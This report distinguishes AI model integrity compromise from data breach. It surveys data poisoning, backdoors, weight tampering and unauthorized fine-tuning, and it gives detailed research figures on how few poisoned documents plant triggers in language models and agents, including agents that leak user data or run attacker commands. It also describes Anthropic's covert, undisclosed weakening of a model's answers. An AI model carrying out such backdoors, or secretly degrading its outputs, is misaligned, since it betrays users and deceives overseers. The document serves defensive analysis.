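# Compromise of an AI model's integrity as a kind of loss distinct from data breach

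## What it means to compromise a model's integrity

An integrity compromise of an artificial intelligence (AI) model is an unauthorized change to the model, or to the data or process that made it, that alters or could alter the model's behavior. In a data breach, by contrast, someone accesses or discloses information without authority. Suppose a hospital uses a model to read scans. A thief who copies the model has committed a breach, but the hospital's own copy still works as before. Someone who alters the model so that it overlooks one kind of tumor can harm patients without taking anything. Both can happen in a single intrusion, because someone who can read a file can sometimes also write to it, but they have to be proved and repaired separately.

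### How developers make a model

Programmers write the instructions that ordinary software follows, but developers of modern AI models have a program learn from examples, using a method called deep learning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that data passes through layers of small processing units, loosely inspired by neurons, and that each connection between two units has a strength, called a weight. The weights are learned numbers that determine how the model turns input into output. When the model makes mistakes in training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve its performance, so nobody chooses them by hand. The largest models have hundreds of billions of weights or more, and a person who opens the file that stores them sees only numbers.

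Developers build a model in overlapping stages. They first collect text, images or other data and clean it, removing duplicates and harmful material. In pre-training, they train the model on billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. This produces a base model with broad knowledge but no particular job. They then fine-tune the base model on examples from one field or with rewards for good answers, until tests show that it does what they want. Along the way they save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, and the finished model is also stored as one or more files. To deploy it, someone loads those files onto servers and connects the model to other software, such as a chat window, a filter for harmful requests or tools for acting on a computer. Developers continue to change the model after release, often through more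 fine-tuning, so customers may be using a different version from one month to the next.

Different companies sometimes carry out different stages. The hospital might rent its model from a firm that fine-tuned a base model that another firm released for download. Each would then hold only part of the model's provenance, the record of where the data and weights came from and who changed them, when and how.

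### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security practitioners sort losses by three properties, which they call the CIA triad. Confidentiality means that sensitive information stays secret, integrity means that data and systems stay authentic and uncorrupted, and availability means that a system works when people need it. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, gives an AI example of each loss. Stealing a model's weights compromises confidentiality, planting hidden behavior in a leading model compromises integrity, and flooding an AI data center with traffic until it stops responding compromises availability.

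A case from October 2026 shows how a loss of confidentiality can leave integrity in doubt. Intruders twice broke into Fireworks AI, which supplies AI systems and tools to more than 10,000 customers. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reported that they obtained billing records, datasets and secrets, meaning the digital keys that let people and programs log in. According to 林 (2026), in *警惕AI資安風險*, they also reached incomplete model weights belonging to some customers. These are losses of confidentiality. But Greig also reported the company's statement that the intruders ran an unauthorized workload after reaching its development machines. People who can run their own programs near a model may be able to change it, and a list of the data they accessed is not enough to show whether they did.

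The research literature uses the word "integrity" more broadly than it is used here. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, counts as an integrity violation any attack that forces an AI system to misperform and produce the outputs an attacker wants. This includes evasion, in which someone alters an input, such as a stop sign, so that an intact model misreads it. An integrity compromise in the narrower sense requires a change to the model or to what made it, so an investigator can hope to find it in a file or a training record.

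The same taxonomy classifies some poisoning of training data as an attack on availability, because a model ruined for everyone is a service nobody can use. The poisoning also changes the model without authorization, so it compromises integrity too. Readers of an incident report or insurance policy therefore need to check which sense of "integrity" it uses.

### Four terms for what an attacker does

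Much of the vocabulary for these attacks comes down to four terms.

- Data poisoning means placing or altering training examples so that the trained model behaves as an attacker wishes. The attacker never has to touch the model, and if the developer gathers data from the public web, does not have to break into anything.
- A backdoor is hidden behavior that appears only under a particular condition, the trigger. The trigger may be a phrase, a square of white pixels in an image or a clue about where the model is running, and in its absence the model works normally.
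- Weight tampering means changing a model's stored or loaded weights directly, without training it on data. Replacing the whole file with another model, which Banerjee and Aarne call a model swap, belongs here too, even if the attacker trained the substitute somewhere else.
- Unauthorized fine-tuning means further training of a finished model by someone without authority, or on data or for a purpose that nobody approved. The culprit can be an outsider or an employee with every right to log in.

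A backdoor can result from any of the other three. Banerjee and Aarne report that data poisoning produced one in 2025. A security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text in public code repositories, and the developers of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese language model, used those repositories for training. Users could then get past the model's safety guardrails. Fine-tuning can also produce a backdoor. In a separate essay, Banerjee describes how researchers at the AI company Anthropic fine-tuned a model on examples in which it behaved normally until it detected a trigger. The backdoor survived standard safety training.

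Weight tampering is a more recent method. Pogorelec (2026), in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, reported on Lazarus, a technique that implants a backdoor through small changes to a model, without retraining. When the trigger appears, the agent (a model connected to tools so that it can act) executes the attacker's command. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026), in *Trained to betray*, described how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints can each lead a coding agent to run an attacker's code. An investigator who has found a trigger and confirmed that it works therefore still does not know how the backdoor was introduced, or at which company.

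Lazarus also gives some reason to question an earlier judgment by Banerjee and Aarne, who ranked direct changes to weights below data poisoning as a threat because such changes are easy to spot. Their examples were crude: setting weights to zero, or adding random noise, which makes the model's error jump. The same reasoning may not apply to a few small changes chosen to plant a single behavior.

### Sabotage and subversion

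Banerjee and Aarne define AI integrity as keeping systems "free from secret or unauthorized modifications that could compromise their outputs or behavior". The word "could" means that a modification counts before it has harmed anyone, as with a backdoor whose trigger has never appeared. The word "secret" extends the definition to people who have authority and hide what they do with it. Banerjee and Aarne worry in particular about executives, who can often override security controls and pass off unusual access as a business need.

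They then divide attacks by purpose. Model sabotage makes the model less intelligent, less able to act on its own, or more expensive to run, while model subversion makes it serve the attacker's interests. Sabotage is easier to notice, since a damaged model tends to do badly on standard tests. Banerjee cautions in the essay that some damage may show up in real work without affecting test scores, and that even a visible drop in scores may not reveal its cause.

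The mildest form of subversion is a consistent political slant, which evaluators can find by asking about the same sensitive topics many times. Backdoors are harder to find because they can lie dormant during an evaluation. The most severe form is what the authors call sophisticated secret loyalties, in which a model schemes for the attacker across many situations without needing a trigger. They judged that the models of the time lacked the awareness and independence for this, but thought that might change in the near future.

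The danger of an ordinary backdoor is less clear than the ranking suggests. Banerjee points to a trade-off that is hard for the attacker to escape. A trigger that occurs in many places, such as any American codebase, can do a great deal of damage, but testing before release will quite plausibly reveal it. An obscure phrase is much easier to hide, but it triggers the backdoor only where the phrase appears. The attacker can get around this limit by planting the phrase in systems they have already penetrated. A narrow backdoor can therefore harm chosen targets even if the model behaves well for everyone else.

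### Why integrity has had less attention

In his June 2025 essay *The Age of Integrity*, security technologist Bruce Schneier distinguishes two meanings of integrity. The narrow one is that nobody tampers with data in storage or in transit, as a killer might by deleting an allergy from a patient's medical record. The broader one also covers honest mistakes, because it requires data to be correct from collection to deletion. Schneier says that most attacks on AI systems are integrity attacks, and that integrity is the biggest security problem for people who build these systems.

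Schneier argues that the security profession has neglected integrity. SC Media's *RSAC 2026* (2026) summarizes a talk Schneier gave in San Francisco in March, which traced how security priorities have changed with the web. In the dot-com years, companies rushed to put everything online, and availability mattered most. The present web emphasizes confidentiality, which explains the attention to encryption, access controls and privacy. Schneier expects the next version, in which AI systems take in data and act on it, to depend on integrity. The talk cited two integrity failures. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike knocked out Windows machines around the world. In the SolarWinds attack of 2020, nobody checked the software maker's update files for malicious changes. Only the SolarWinds case involved an attacker and an unauthorized change, so the CrowdStrike case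 counts as an integrity failure only in Schneier's broad sense of the term.

This history is a sketch based on examples rather than measurements. An obvious objection is that integrity tools are old and widely used. Schneier lists digital signatures, checksums, the undo button, and the reboot, which returns a computer to a known good state. Many date from the 1960s and 1970s.

Checksums and reboots solve only part of the problem for AI models. A checksum is a short value computed from a file, and it changes if the file changes. An operator can use it to confirm that the weights on a server match a trusted saved copy of the model. But if the training data was poisoned, the saved copy is bad too, so the checksum matches and a reboot loads the same bad weights. Banerjee and Aarne make the related point that security tools can flag a malicious change to code, whereas poisoned examples become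 part of the model's learned behavior and leave no obvious trace.

They explain the neglect mainly by incentives. A company looks after availability without prompting because an outage immediately costs it revenue. Confidentiality at least has a framework, in the research organization RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, but they knew of no equivalent for integrity. Their view of who the attackers are may also help explain the gap. They think that criminals seeking money have better options, such as ransomware or selling stolen weights, and that hostile states are the most likely to corrupt a model. If that is right, most companies will have had little experience of the problem, though they may still be exposed to it.

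### How the loss differs from a data breach

Banerjee and Aarne begin their report with an invented case that illustrates the difference in timing. In 2028, Chinese intelligence officers poison the training data of a widely used coding agent, which then writes subtle flaws into American software. The developer finds out nine months later. By then, every system updated with the agent's help is suspect, and companies have to rewrite code because they cannot tell which parts are safe. Banerjee concedes that testing might well have caught such a broad trigger. The case still shows why the exposure period, the time from an altered model's first use to its withdrawal, measures only part of the harm. Even if the developer withdraws the model in an afternoon, the code it wrote remains in companies' systems.

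The two losses also differ in how far they can be repaired. A company with a known-good version can put a sound model back in service, but nobody can make copied information secret again. Schneier lists what else recovery requires among the open research questions. Some laws define a breach broadly enough to include altered data, but the comparison below uses the word in its ordinary sense.

| | Data breach | Integrity compromise |
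|---|---|---|
| What is harmed | The secrecy of information, such as weights, training data, users' inputs or billing records | The model's behavior, and the reliability of whatever people have made or decided with its help |
| Who is harmed | The people whom the information describes and the companies that own it | People who rely on the outputs, some of whom may not know that a model was involved; also the owner, who has paid for a model it cannot trust |
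| When the harm begins and stops | It begins when an unauthorized person sees or copies the information, and has no definite end, since nobody can recall every copy | It can begin with the first use of the altered model, or, for a backdoor, when the trigger first appears. Withdrawal stops new bad outputs; earlier ones can go on causing damage |
| What shows it happened | Access logs, records of unusual transfers, stolen data on offer for sale | A mismatch with a known-good version, an unexplained entry or gap in the provenance, or strange behavior in tests. Poisoned data may leave no obvious sign in the finished model |
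| What repairs it | New credentials and closed gaps prevent further loss; nothing restores the secrecy of what has gone | Restoring a known-good version or, if there is none, retraining on clean data, followed by a review of what the altered model produced |

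## Deciding whether an event is an integrity compromise

Suppose the hospital's model starts to miss tumors, or a stranger's name turns up in the access logs of the server that holds it. Neither fact shows what kind of loss the hospital has suffered. Three questions settle most cases:

1. Did something that shapes the model's behavior change?
2. Did whoever made the change lack the authority to make it?
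3. Did the model behave differently as a result, or could it?

If the answer to all three is yes, the event is an integrity compromise.

### What each question requires

A model's behavior depends on more than its weights and training data. An operator usually gives the model a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that it receives ahead of each user's message, and may also connect it to documents or filters. Banerjee and Aarne take a wide view and include the infrastructure that trains and runs a model among the things that must stay free of tampering. A change to the weights, or to the data or process that produced them, compromises the model itself, while a change to the prompt, documents or filters compromises the deployed system but not the model. The operator can repair the system by correcting some text, whereas an altered model has to be restored or retrained.

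Someone has authority to change a model only if the people entitled to decide how it behaves approved that particular change. A working password is not enough. An employee who skips the required review lacks authority, and so does one who gets approval by lying about what the change does. The evidence of authority is an approval record that matches what actually changed.

The word "could" in the last question needs a limit, since almost any edit might matter in theory. A reasonable limit is that somebody can describe how the change would affect the model's outputs. If a filter discards poisoned examples before training begins, the attack has failed and the model's integrity is intact.

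"Not known" is also an acceptable answer, and often the right one early in an investigation. Investigators then record the event as a suspected compromise and note what evidence would settle the question.

### DeepSeek R1: an inference from behavior

The best-known report of a poisoned commercial model does not firmly establish what changed. *Poison in the Pipeline* (Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator, 2025) describes a short request that made DeepSeek R1 drop its safety guardrails. The request mentioned the online name of Pliny, who kept a public repository of jailbreaks (prompts that get models past their guardrails) for more than 25 models. The request worked without an internet connection, so R1 could not have looked up the repository while answering. Figueroa and Pliny concluded that DeepSeek must have trained R1 on the repository. They also pointed to a July 2024 prediction by Dominick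 Romano, who hosted online discussions about AI, that planted text would take about six months to show up in new models. The discovery came in late January 2025.

The offline result rules out a live lookup, but R1 could still have learned about Pliny from the many other places where people discuss jailbreaks, or its guardrails may have been weak against requests of this type. The six-month interval is consistent with poisoning but also with these explanations. Figueroa and Pliny did not report inspecting the training data or getting confirmation from DeepSeek. Banerjee and Aarne present the poisoning as fact, but they rely on this same account, so their report is not independent evidence.

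Because DeepSeek published R1's weights, anyone can test whether the name matters by repeating the request with an invented name in place of Pliny's. If the request works just as often, the name has no effect, and the case for poisoning becomes much weaker. If it fails, R1 had learned something about Pliny, though only DeepSeek's records could show where it learned this.

It is also hard to say whether anyone acted without authority, because Pliny was free to publish the text and DeepSeek chose what to collect. Data poisoning requires an intention to shape the trained model, and Figueroa and Pliny do not describe a plan to influence DeepSeek's training in particular. If Pliny published the jailbreaks only for other people to use, DeepSeek contaminated its own data through careless collection. The model would be just as unsafe and the repair would be the same, but there would be no attacker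 to pursue. On the present evidence, this is a suspected compromise.

### Grok: changed instructions, unchanged weights

Elon Musk's company xAI runs the chatbot Grok on the social network X. In February 2025, users noticed that Grok's system prompt told it to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Nolan (2025) reported in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* that xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin said an employee had made the change without asking anyone for confirmation. The company reversed the change once users pointed it out.

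In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. According to xAI's explanation, reported by the technology news site VentureBeat, someone had bypassed the company's code review and made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14. xAI said the change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic.

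In both cases the answers changed with the instructions, while xAI reported no change to the weights, so these were compromises of the deployed system. The May change was more clearly unauthorized, if xAI's account is accurate. In the February case, according to eWeek, Babuschkin also said that code reviewers had missed the change. If that means they reviewed it without noticing what it did, the employee followed at least part of the procedure, and the event looks more like a poor decision than tampering. An investigator could tell which it was from the review log.

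Outsiders have only the company's word on whether a change was authorized, and a company has a motive to call an embarrassing change unauthorized because that puts the blame on one person. VentureBeat noted that xAI named nobody and did not explain how the change had got past its approval process. It also quoted a reply from Grok blaming a "rogue employee". An investigator should give such replies no weight, because a chatbot has no record of who edited its instructions and may be repeating what people have already posted.

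After the May incident, xAI promised to publish its prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, add checks on employees' edits, and set up round-the-clock monitoring. Publishing the prompt lets outsiders see whether it has changed, which is how users caught the February edit. Publishing weights would help much less, because outsiders could detect a change but could not tell from the numbers what it meant.

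### Hugging Face: files that attack the computer

Criminals have used Hugging Face, a website where people share models and datasets, to spread malicious software. *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), by the security company HiddenLayer, describes a fake copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model. The impostors copied the model's description almost word for word but told visitors to run an extra program. On Windows machines, the program installed software that stole passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallets. The repository reached the top of the site's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer judged these figures almost certainly inflated because 657 of the 667 accounts that liked it had names in one of two machine-made patterns.

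An older method hides the malicious code in the model file. Some file formats, including the common pickle format, can hold instructions that a computer runs as it loads the model. JFrog's *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor*, published in 2024, reports about 100 malicious models on Hugging Face and examines one that would have given a stranger control of the computer. JFrog uses "backdoor" in the usual software security sense of a way into a machine, not a trigger that changes a model's answers. CNCF's *nullifAI*, an entry in a catalog of software supply chain attacks, records two more malicious pickle files from February 2025, which Hugging Face removed within 24 hours of learning about them.

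These cases are not integrity compromises, because nothing that shapes a model's judgment changed. OpenAI's own Privacy Filter was unaltered. A model in an infected pickle file may still answer every question correctly, even though loading the file gives an attacker control of the computer. The poisoned checkpoints that Minnich and colleagues described are integrity compromises, because their weights lead a coding agent to run the attacker's code.

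Malware that steals credentials can still lead to an integrity compromise later. HiddenLayer advises anyone who ran the fake program to replace every credential stored on the machine, including cloud service keys. If one of those keys gave access to stored model weights, the thief could have altered a model there. The owner therefore has to check every model that the stolen credentials could reach, even though the malware itself did not alter any of them.

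### Near cases

Several other events resemble an integrity compromise to the people who notice them.

| Event | What changed | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection: someone hides instructions in text that the model reads | The input | An attack on an intact model, unless it leads the model to alter something lasting |
| A poisoned document store | Documents that the model consults before answering | A compromise of the deployed system |
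| Drift: performance falls because the world no longer resembles the training data | The conditions of use | No compromise |
| An authorized but bad update | Weights, code or instructions, with approval | A product failure |
| A provider's silent change | The model or its settings, with the provider's approval | No compromise, though perhaps a breach of contract |
| Theft of weights followed by tampering | The stolen copy | A data breach for the owner, and an integrity compromise for anyone who receives the altered copy as genuine |

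Prompt injection can be an integrity compromise. An agent that reads a malicious web page may save the page's hidden instructions to its memory or write them into the document store. The deployed system is then no longer intact, because the instructions will affect later conversations with other people. If the operator fine-tunes the model on those conversations, the weights may be corrupted too.

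In a hospital, drift is the easiest of these to confuse with tampering. A new scanner may produce images unlike those in the training data, so the model misses more tumors even though its file is identical to the trusted copy. A matching file suggests drift, unless the trusted copy was itself compromised.

One example of a bad update is from July 2025, when Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler, and at one point called itself "MechaHitler". According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI traced this to a July 7 code update that unexpectedly restored old instructions. One of these told Grok to match the tone and context of the post it was answering, which led it to echo extremist users. The update was live for 16 hours. By xAI's account, nobody exceeded their authority, so this was a product failure.

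To users on X, the July episode would have looked much like the one in May, with a chatbot suddenly producing ugly political material. Only the record of who approved what distinguishes the two episodes. The July investigation also shows how much easier it is to diagnose a problem in a prompt than one in a model's weights. Engineers ran experiments, some of which removed parts of the instructions, until they had identified three passages responsible for the behavior, but nobody can go through billions of weights in the same way.

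When a provider silently changes its own model, the question is whose authority counts. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a restriction that, without telling the user, weakened its answers to some requests about developing advanced AI. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the company had disclosed the restriction in a paragraph of the model's 319-page system card, a document about safety testing, and expected the restriction to affect roughly 0.03% of traffic. Critics called it "secret sabotage". Within about a day Anthropic apologized and said it would make the restriction visible.

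The restriction was not an integrity compromise, because Anthropic had the authority to decide how its own model behaved. The critics complained about honesty toward customers, which is a separate matter. Banerjee and Aarne's definition, which covers "secret or unauthorized" modifications, comes closer to including the restriction, though its publication in the system card made it at most partly secret. A customer who didn't know about the system card would have had trouble telling the weakened answers from the results of an attack, and might never have noticed them, since they affected 0.03% of traffic. Only the provider can confirm whether it authorized a change, so a written inquiry to the provider is an early step for any customer with a suspect model.

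The classification in the last row of the table depends on where the thief puts the altered weights. If they stay on the thief's own computers, the owner's model is intact. If the thief writes them back to the owner's server, the owner has suffered both a data breach and an integrity compromise. The thief may also publish them under the owner's name, and the fake Privacy Filter shows how quickly a counterfeit can rise in a public ranking.

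### Whether the category is needed

A security manager could fairly object that this is ordinary system compromise under a new name. People have been changing files without permission for decades, and the remedies are familiar. CNCF classifies the malicious pickle files as a failure of "Trust and Signing", a category that could apply to any downloaded program. After the May incident, xAI adopted stricter review and closer monitoring, which are standard measures for a software company.

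One reply, from *When the Playbook Breaks* (Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues, 2026), is that prompt injection, data poisoning, model poisoning, misuse of an AI system's tools and rogue agents need not involve malicious software, a stolen credential or a break-in. For example, when someone manipulates a chatbot into revealing another customer's data, the network records a normal, successful request. The DeepSeek case, if Figueroa and Pliny are right about it, involved no intrusion either. This reply supports a broad category of AI security incidents that includes both prompt injection and poisoning, but it does not show that changes to the model need a separate category.

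The better argument is that malware and altered weights need different repairs. HiddenLayer tells victims of the fake Privacy Filter to wipe the infected computer and set it up again, which removes the malware. Wiping the computer would not fix altered weights, because the owner would copy them back afterward. Meghnagi and colleagues add that most software recoveries end with a patch, whereas an AI system may need further fine-tuning or a different model version. Either can change seemingly unrelated behavior, so the operator has to test the whole system again.

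Others would say that a model giving bad answers is a defective product, whatever the cause. *Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 paper from the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter, mentions two examples. Air Canada paid damages to a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed, and the property company Zillow wrote off $304 million on homes it had bought based on an algorithm's decisions. The paper attributes neither loss to an attacker, but the passenger would have been no better off if someone had tampered with the chatbot.

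The passenger does not need to know whether the fault was an ordinary defect or a backdoor, but the engineers who have to fix the model do. They can usually reproduce an ordinary defect by repeating the conditions in which it appeared, but they cannot reproduce a backdoor's effect without knowing its trigger. An attacker who made one change may also have made others, so correcting the fault that customers complained about is not enough.

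Separating the two kinds of loss is useful even when one intrusion causes both, as often happens and may have happened at Fireworks AI. A company can record two losses from one event, and a company that records only the stolen data may never check whether the model was altered. Guy Carpenter's paper shows how combining categories can mislead. Under the phrase "availability or integrity compromises" it lists several ChatGPT outages, a tampered release of PyTorch (a software library for building models) with at least 2,300 malicious downloads, and more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face. It describes no model whose behavior anyone had altered, so an underwriter who treated the list as a history of integrity losses would be basing prices on outages and malware.

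The skeptics have the stronger argument about prompts and document stores, since people can read these and ordinary editing controls work well. The separate category is useful for weights and training data, where an unauthorized change may be unreadable and may survive every standard recovery step. It need not require a new team or procedure. Adding a line about the model's state to the incident report, and requiring someone to fill it in before closing the case, would provide most of the benefit.

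### How thin the record is

Skeptics are also right that confirmed cases are few. The poisoning of DeepSeek R1 has only been inferred, xAI confirmed changes only to instructions and code, and the Hugging Face files were used to attack computers rather than models. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, accused an intern of sabotaging its model training in 2024, but an intern is an insider. None of these is a confirmed case of an outsider altering the weights of a model that customers were using. Researchers at Microsoft have built such attacks and shown that they work, so the danger is real, but this doesn't show how often such attacks happen.

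The known cases came to light in ways that a careful attacker would avoid by keeping quiet, choosing a narrow trigger and adding no code. Pliny publicized the DeepSeek jailbreak. Grok posts its answers in public, where journalists and users can compare them. Scanners find malicious files on Hugging Face by looking for program code, so they would pass a file that contained only subtly altered weights.

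Victims may also mistake the effects for ordinary error. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a compromised coding agent that adds flaws at a rate within the normal range for AI-written software, so its users have no reason to be suspicious. Inspecting the training data may not help much. Banerjee and Aarne cite Anthropic research in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with up to 13 billion parameters, and someone inspecting a sample of a huge dataset will probably miss so few.

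However, the record exaggerates the more conspicuous events. JFrog said its count of about 100 models included only real, harmful payloads, but it acknowledged in the same article that most "malicious" payloads on the site were attempts by researchers and bug hunters to show that an attack was possible. When JFrog connected a decoy computer to one suspected attacker's server, the decoy received no commands before the connection ended a day later. JFrog sells protection against malicious models, and 0DIN, which published the DeepSeek account, sells tools for finding security weaknesses in generative AI systems, so both have a commercial reason to publicize what they find.

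Nobody can calculate a rate of integrity compromise from the published cases. The list is short, which could mean either that attacks are rare or that they are common and well hidden. To find out which is true, organizations would have to examine models that appear healthy and report how many they checked, including those in which they found nothing.

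## How each kind of tampering changes a model and what traces it leaves

When a model appears healthy, where to look for tampering depends on how someone could have changed it. Poisoned web pages, an edited file and a flipped bit in memory can all produce a bad model, but they require different access and leave evidence in different places. Ordinary tests seldom reveal the change. In research on backdoors, the altered model usually scores about as well as a clean one. Some memory faults are an exception because they ruin a model at once. Otherwise, the better evidence is in the training data, the stored files, and the logs of which people and machines handled them.

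### Poisoned pre-training data

An attacker who poisons pre-training data needs no access to the developer's systems, only a place to publish text that the developer will collect.

The attack works because of how a language model learns. During training, the model reads a passage and predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the token that really came next a little more likely. An ordinary phrase appears in many documents with many different continuations, so the adjustments partly cancel out. A rare trigger may appear only in the poisoned documents, where the same kind of response always follows it, so the adjustments reinforce each other. The model still learns to continue text normally when the trigger is absent.

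Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes the result as a learned "conditional instruction", which exists only as a pattern in the weights.

The figure of 250 malicious documents that Banerjee and Aarne cite comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%, which for a large model would be an impractical amount of text. Souly and colleagues trained 72 language models from scratch to test whether a fixed number of documents would be enough.

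Their models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (here the same as weights). The team trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data and ran every combination three times.

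The backdoor made a model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. The team measured this by comparing the perplexity, or unpredictability, of the model's text with and without the trigger on 300 test prompts. An increase of 50 meant the text was noticeably degraded. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 in models of every size by the end of training, but with 100 the attack failed.

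The extra clean text in the larger models' training data made almost no difference to how well the poison worked. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models also learn from fewer examples, which may offset the dilution of the poison. They also tested a second backdoor, which made a model with 6.9 billion parameters switch from English to German. Its success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen and much less on their share of the data.

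The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. If clean and poisoned documents were about the same length, roughly one in 620,000 was poisoned. An inspector who read 10,000 random documents would have less than a 2% chance of seeing a poisoned one.

The experiment leaves out much of what happens to a commercial model. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive the fine-tuning that turns a base model into a product, or whether 250 documents could teach a model to do anything more complicated than produce gibberish or switch languages. They put the poisoned documents directly into the training set, without any filtering that might have removed them. The leading commercial models also have far more than 13 billion parameters.

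Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) partly filled this gap in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained three models, with 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each, and poisoned 0.1% of the text. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that types commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run an attacker's program.

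The most effective trigger was a file path containing a particular company's name, which could easily occur in an innocent request on that company's machines. After all the clean training, the largest model issued the malicious command on 92.7% of triggered prompts, the middle model on 51.9%, and the smallest on 13.1%. These rates favor the attacker because Hu and colleagues gave the agent 32 tries at each prompt and counted a success if any try produced the command. With a rare string of symbols as the trigger, the largest model's rate was only 10.5%.

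Ordinary tests did not reveal the poisoning. After pre-training, the poisoned models with 4 billion parameters averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, and the clean one averaged 58.3%. After the final stage of training, the poisoned agents did about as well as the clean agent at ordinary commands. They never issued the malicious command on a standard set of prompts without the trigger.

An attack on a real agent probably takes many more than 250 documents. The 0.1% rate in this experiment amounted to about 500,000 documents. When Hu and colleagues cut the number to 2,500, the agent issued the command on only 1.4% of prompts. That result comes from a single training run with the weaker trigger, and they did not try the stronger one at that level. The success rate rose with model size, which suggests that larger models may be more vulnerable, but nobody has published the same test on a model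 of commercial scale. The evidence therefore does not support stating in an incident report that 250 documents are enough to compromise a commercial agent.

The main trace of this route is the poisoned text, provided the developer kept an exact copy of the training data with each page's address and date. The attacker can edit or delete the original page after the developer has collected it. The text is hard to find even in a complete copy. Hu and colleagues' most effective documents read like ordinary technical notes, with no strange formatting for a filter to catch, and investigators can search for the trigger only once they know what it is.

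Saved checkpoints are the next best evidence. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, the backdoor appeared partway through training, once the model had trained on enough poisoned examples. An investigator who knows the trigger can test it on successive checkpoints to find roughly when the behavior began. The finished model may also retain a trace, since AI News reported that Microsoft researchers have linked poisoning to memorization of the training text.

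### Poisoned fine-tuning data

Fine-tuning uses far less data than pre-training, so each bad example has more influence. *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation*, a 2025 paper, calls this stage "arguably more accessible" to attackers. The attacker has to get examples into a smaller and usually more closely managed collection, perhaps by working for a contractor that writes them or by publishing a dataset that looks useful. Souly and colleagues caution that researchers have studied the practical side of this less than they have studied web poisoning.

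Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned two finished models, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 hardly changed the number of poisoned examples needed. Without the trigger, the Llama models still refused such requests and performed normally on standard benchmarks, so they would have passed an ordinary safety test.

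In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) studied agents instead of chatbots. Developers often train an agent on recordings of what another agent saw and what it did next. The team added poisoned recordings to about 4,000 clean ones from a simulated online shop. In the poisoned recordings, the agent sent the user's confidential information to an outside server when it encountered the trigger.

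The attack success rate was zero with 40 poisoned recordings, 1.02% with 80, and 97.13% with 100, which made up 2.5% of the set. The pattern was similar in a separate test of web browsing, which used 45,000 clean examples. The attack began to work at 225 poisoned examples, and at 454, about 1% of the set, it succeeded 99.1% of the time.

Because the threshold is so sharp, a few dozen bad examples in a training set show that someone may have attempted an attack, but not that the attack changed the model, so the investigator still has to test it. The threshold also depends on the model, the task and the trigger. In the shop test, with 5% poisoning, the attack succeeded 47% of the time on a model with 3 billion parameters and more than 99% of the time on models with 7 billion to 32 billion.

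The poisoned agents did their normal work about as well as agents trained on clean data. Fine-tuning on mostly good examples can even make a poisoned model more useful than it was before. In one shop experiment, an untuned model completed 22.6% of tasks and the poisoned version completed 43.8%, so a developer who compared only those scores would have approved the poisoned model for release.

Backdoors are easier to notice when they lower a model's task performance. When Boisvert and colleagues trained a browsing agent to go to the attacker's website instead of leaking data, it completed only 5% of its tasks, because an agent can't easily finish a task after leaving for another site, as it can after leaking data. Random-looking triggers also needed much more poisoned data. Raising the poisoned share to 25% made one such trigger more effective but cut task success from 21.6% to 11.4%. Performance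 monitoring can therefore catch attacks that disrupt the agent's work, though it would have missed the data leak.

Boisvert and colleagues also showed that an attacker can use prompt injection to poison a dataset they can't edit, and so cause a lasting compromise in a model trained on it. They hid instructions in web pages and in the output of a tool that a data-collecting agent used. The agent sometimes obeyed, and recordings of its mistakes went into the training data for a second agent. When the same instructions appeared, the second agent carried out the malicious action in 100% of shop tests and 91.65% of web tests, up from 17% and 41% before training.

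Fine-tuning sets are small enough to keep in full, so the poisoned examples should be among the easiest traces to preserve. It also helps to record who supplied each example, when it arrived and which version of the dataset each training job used. If the data came from an agent browsing the web, recordings of its sessions may still contain the hidden instructions after the page has changed. Automated screening cannot replace these records, because the four screening models that Boisvert and colleagues tried missed most of the poisoned examples in the shop data.

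### Edited weights and altered copies

Someone who can write to a model's weight file can change the model without poisoning any data. That person could be an employee with access to the model before release, an intruder who has taken over such an employee's account, or a stranger who offers an altered copy for download.

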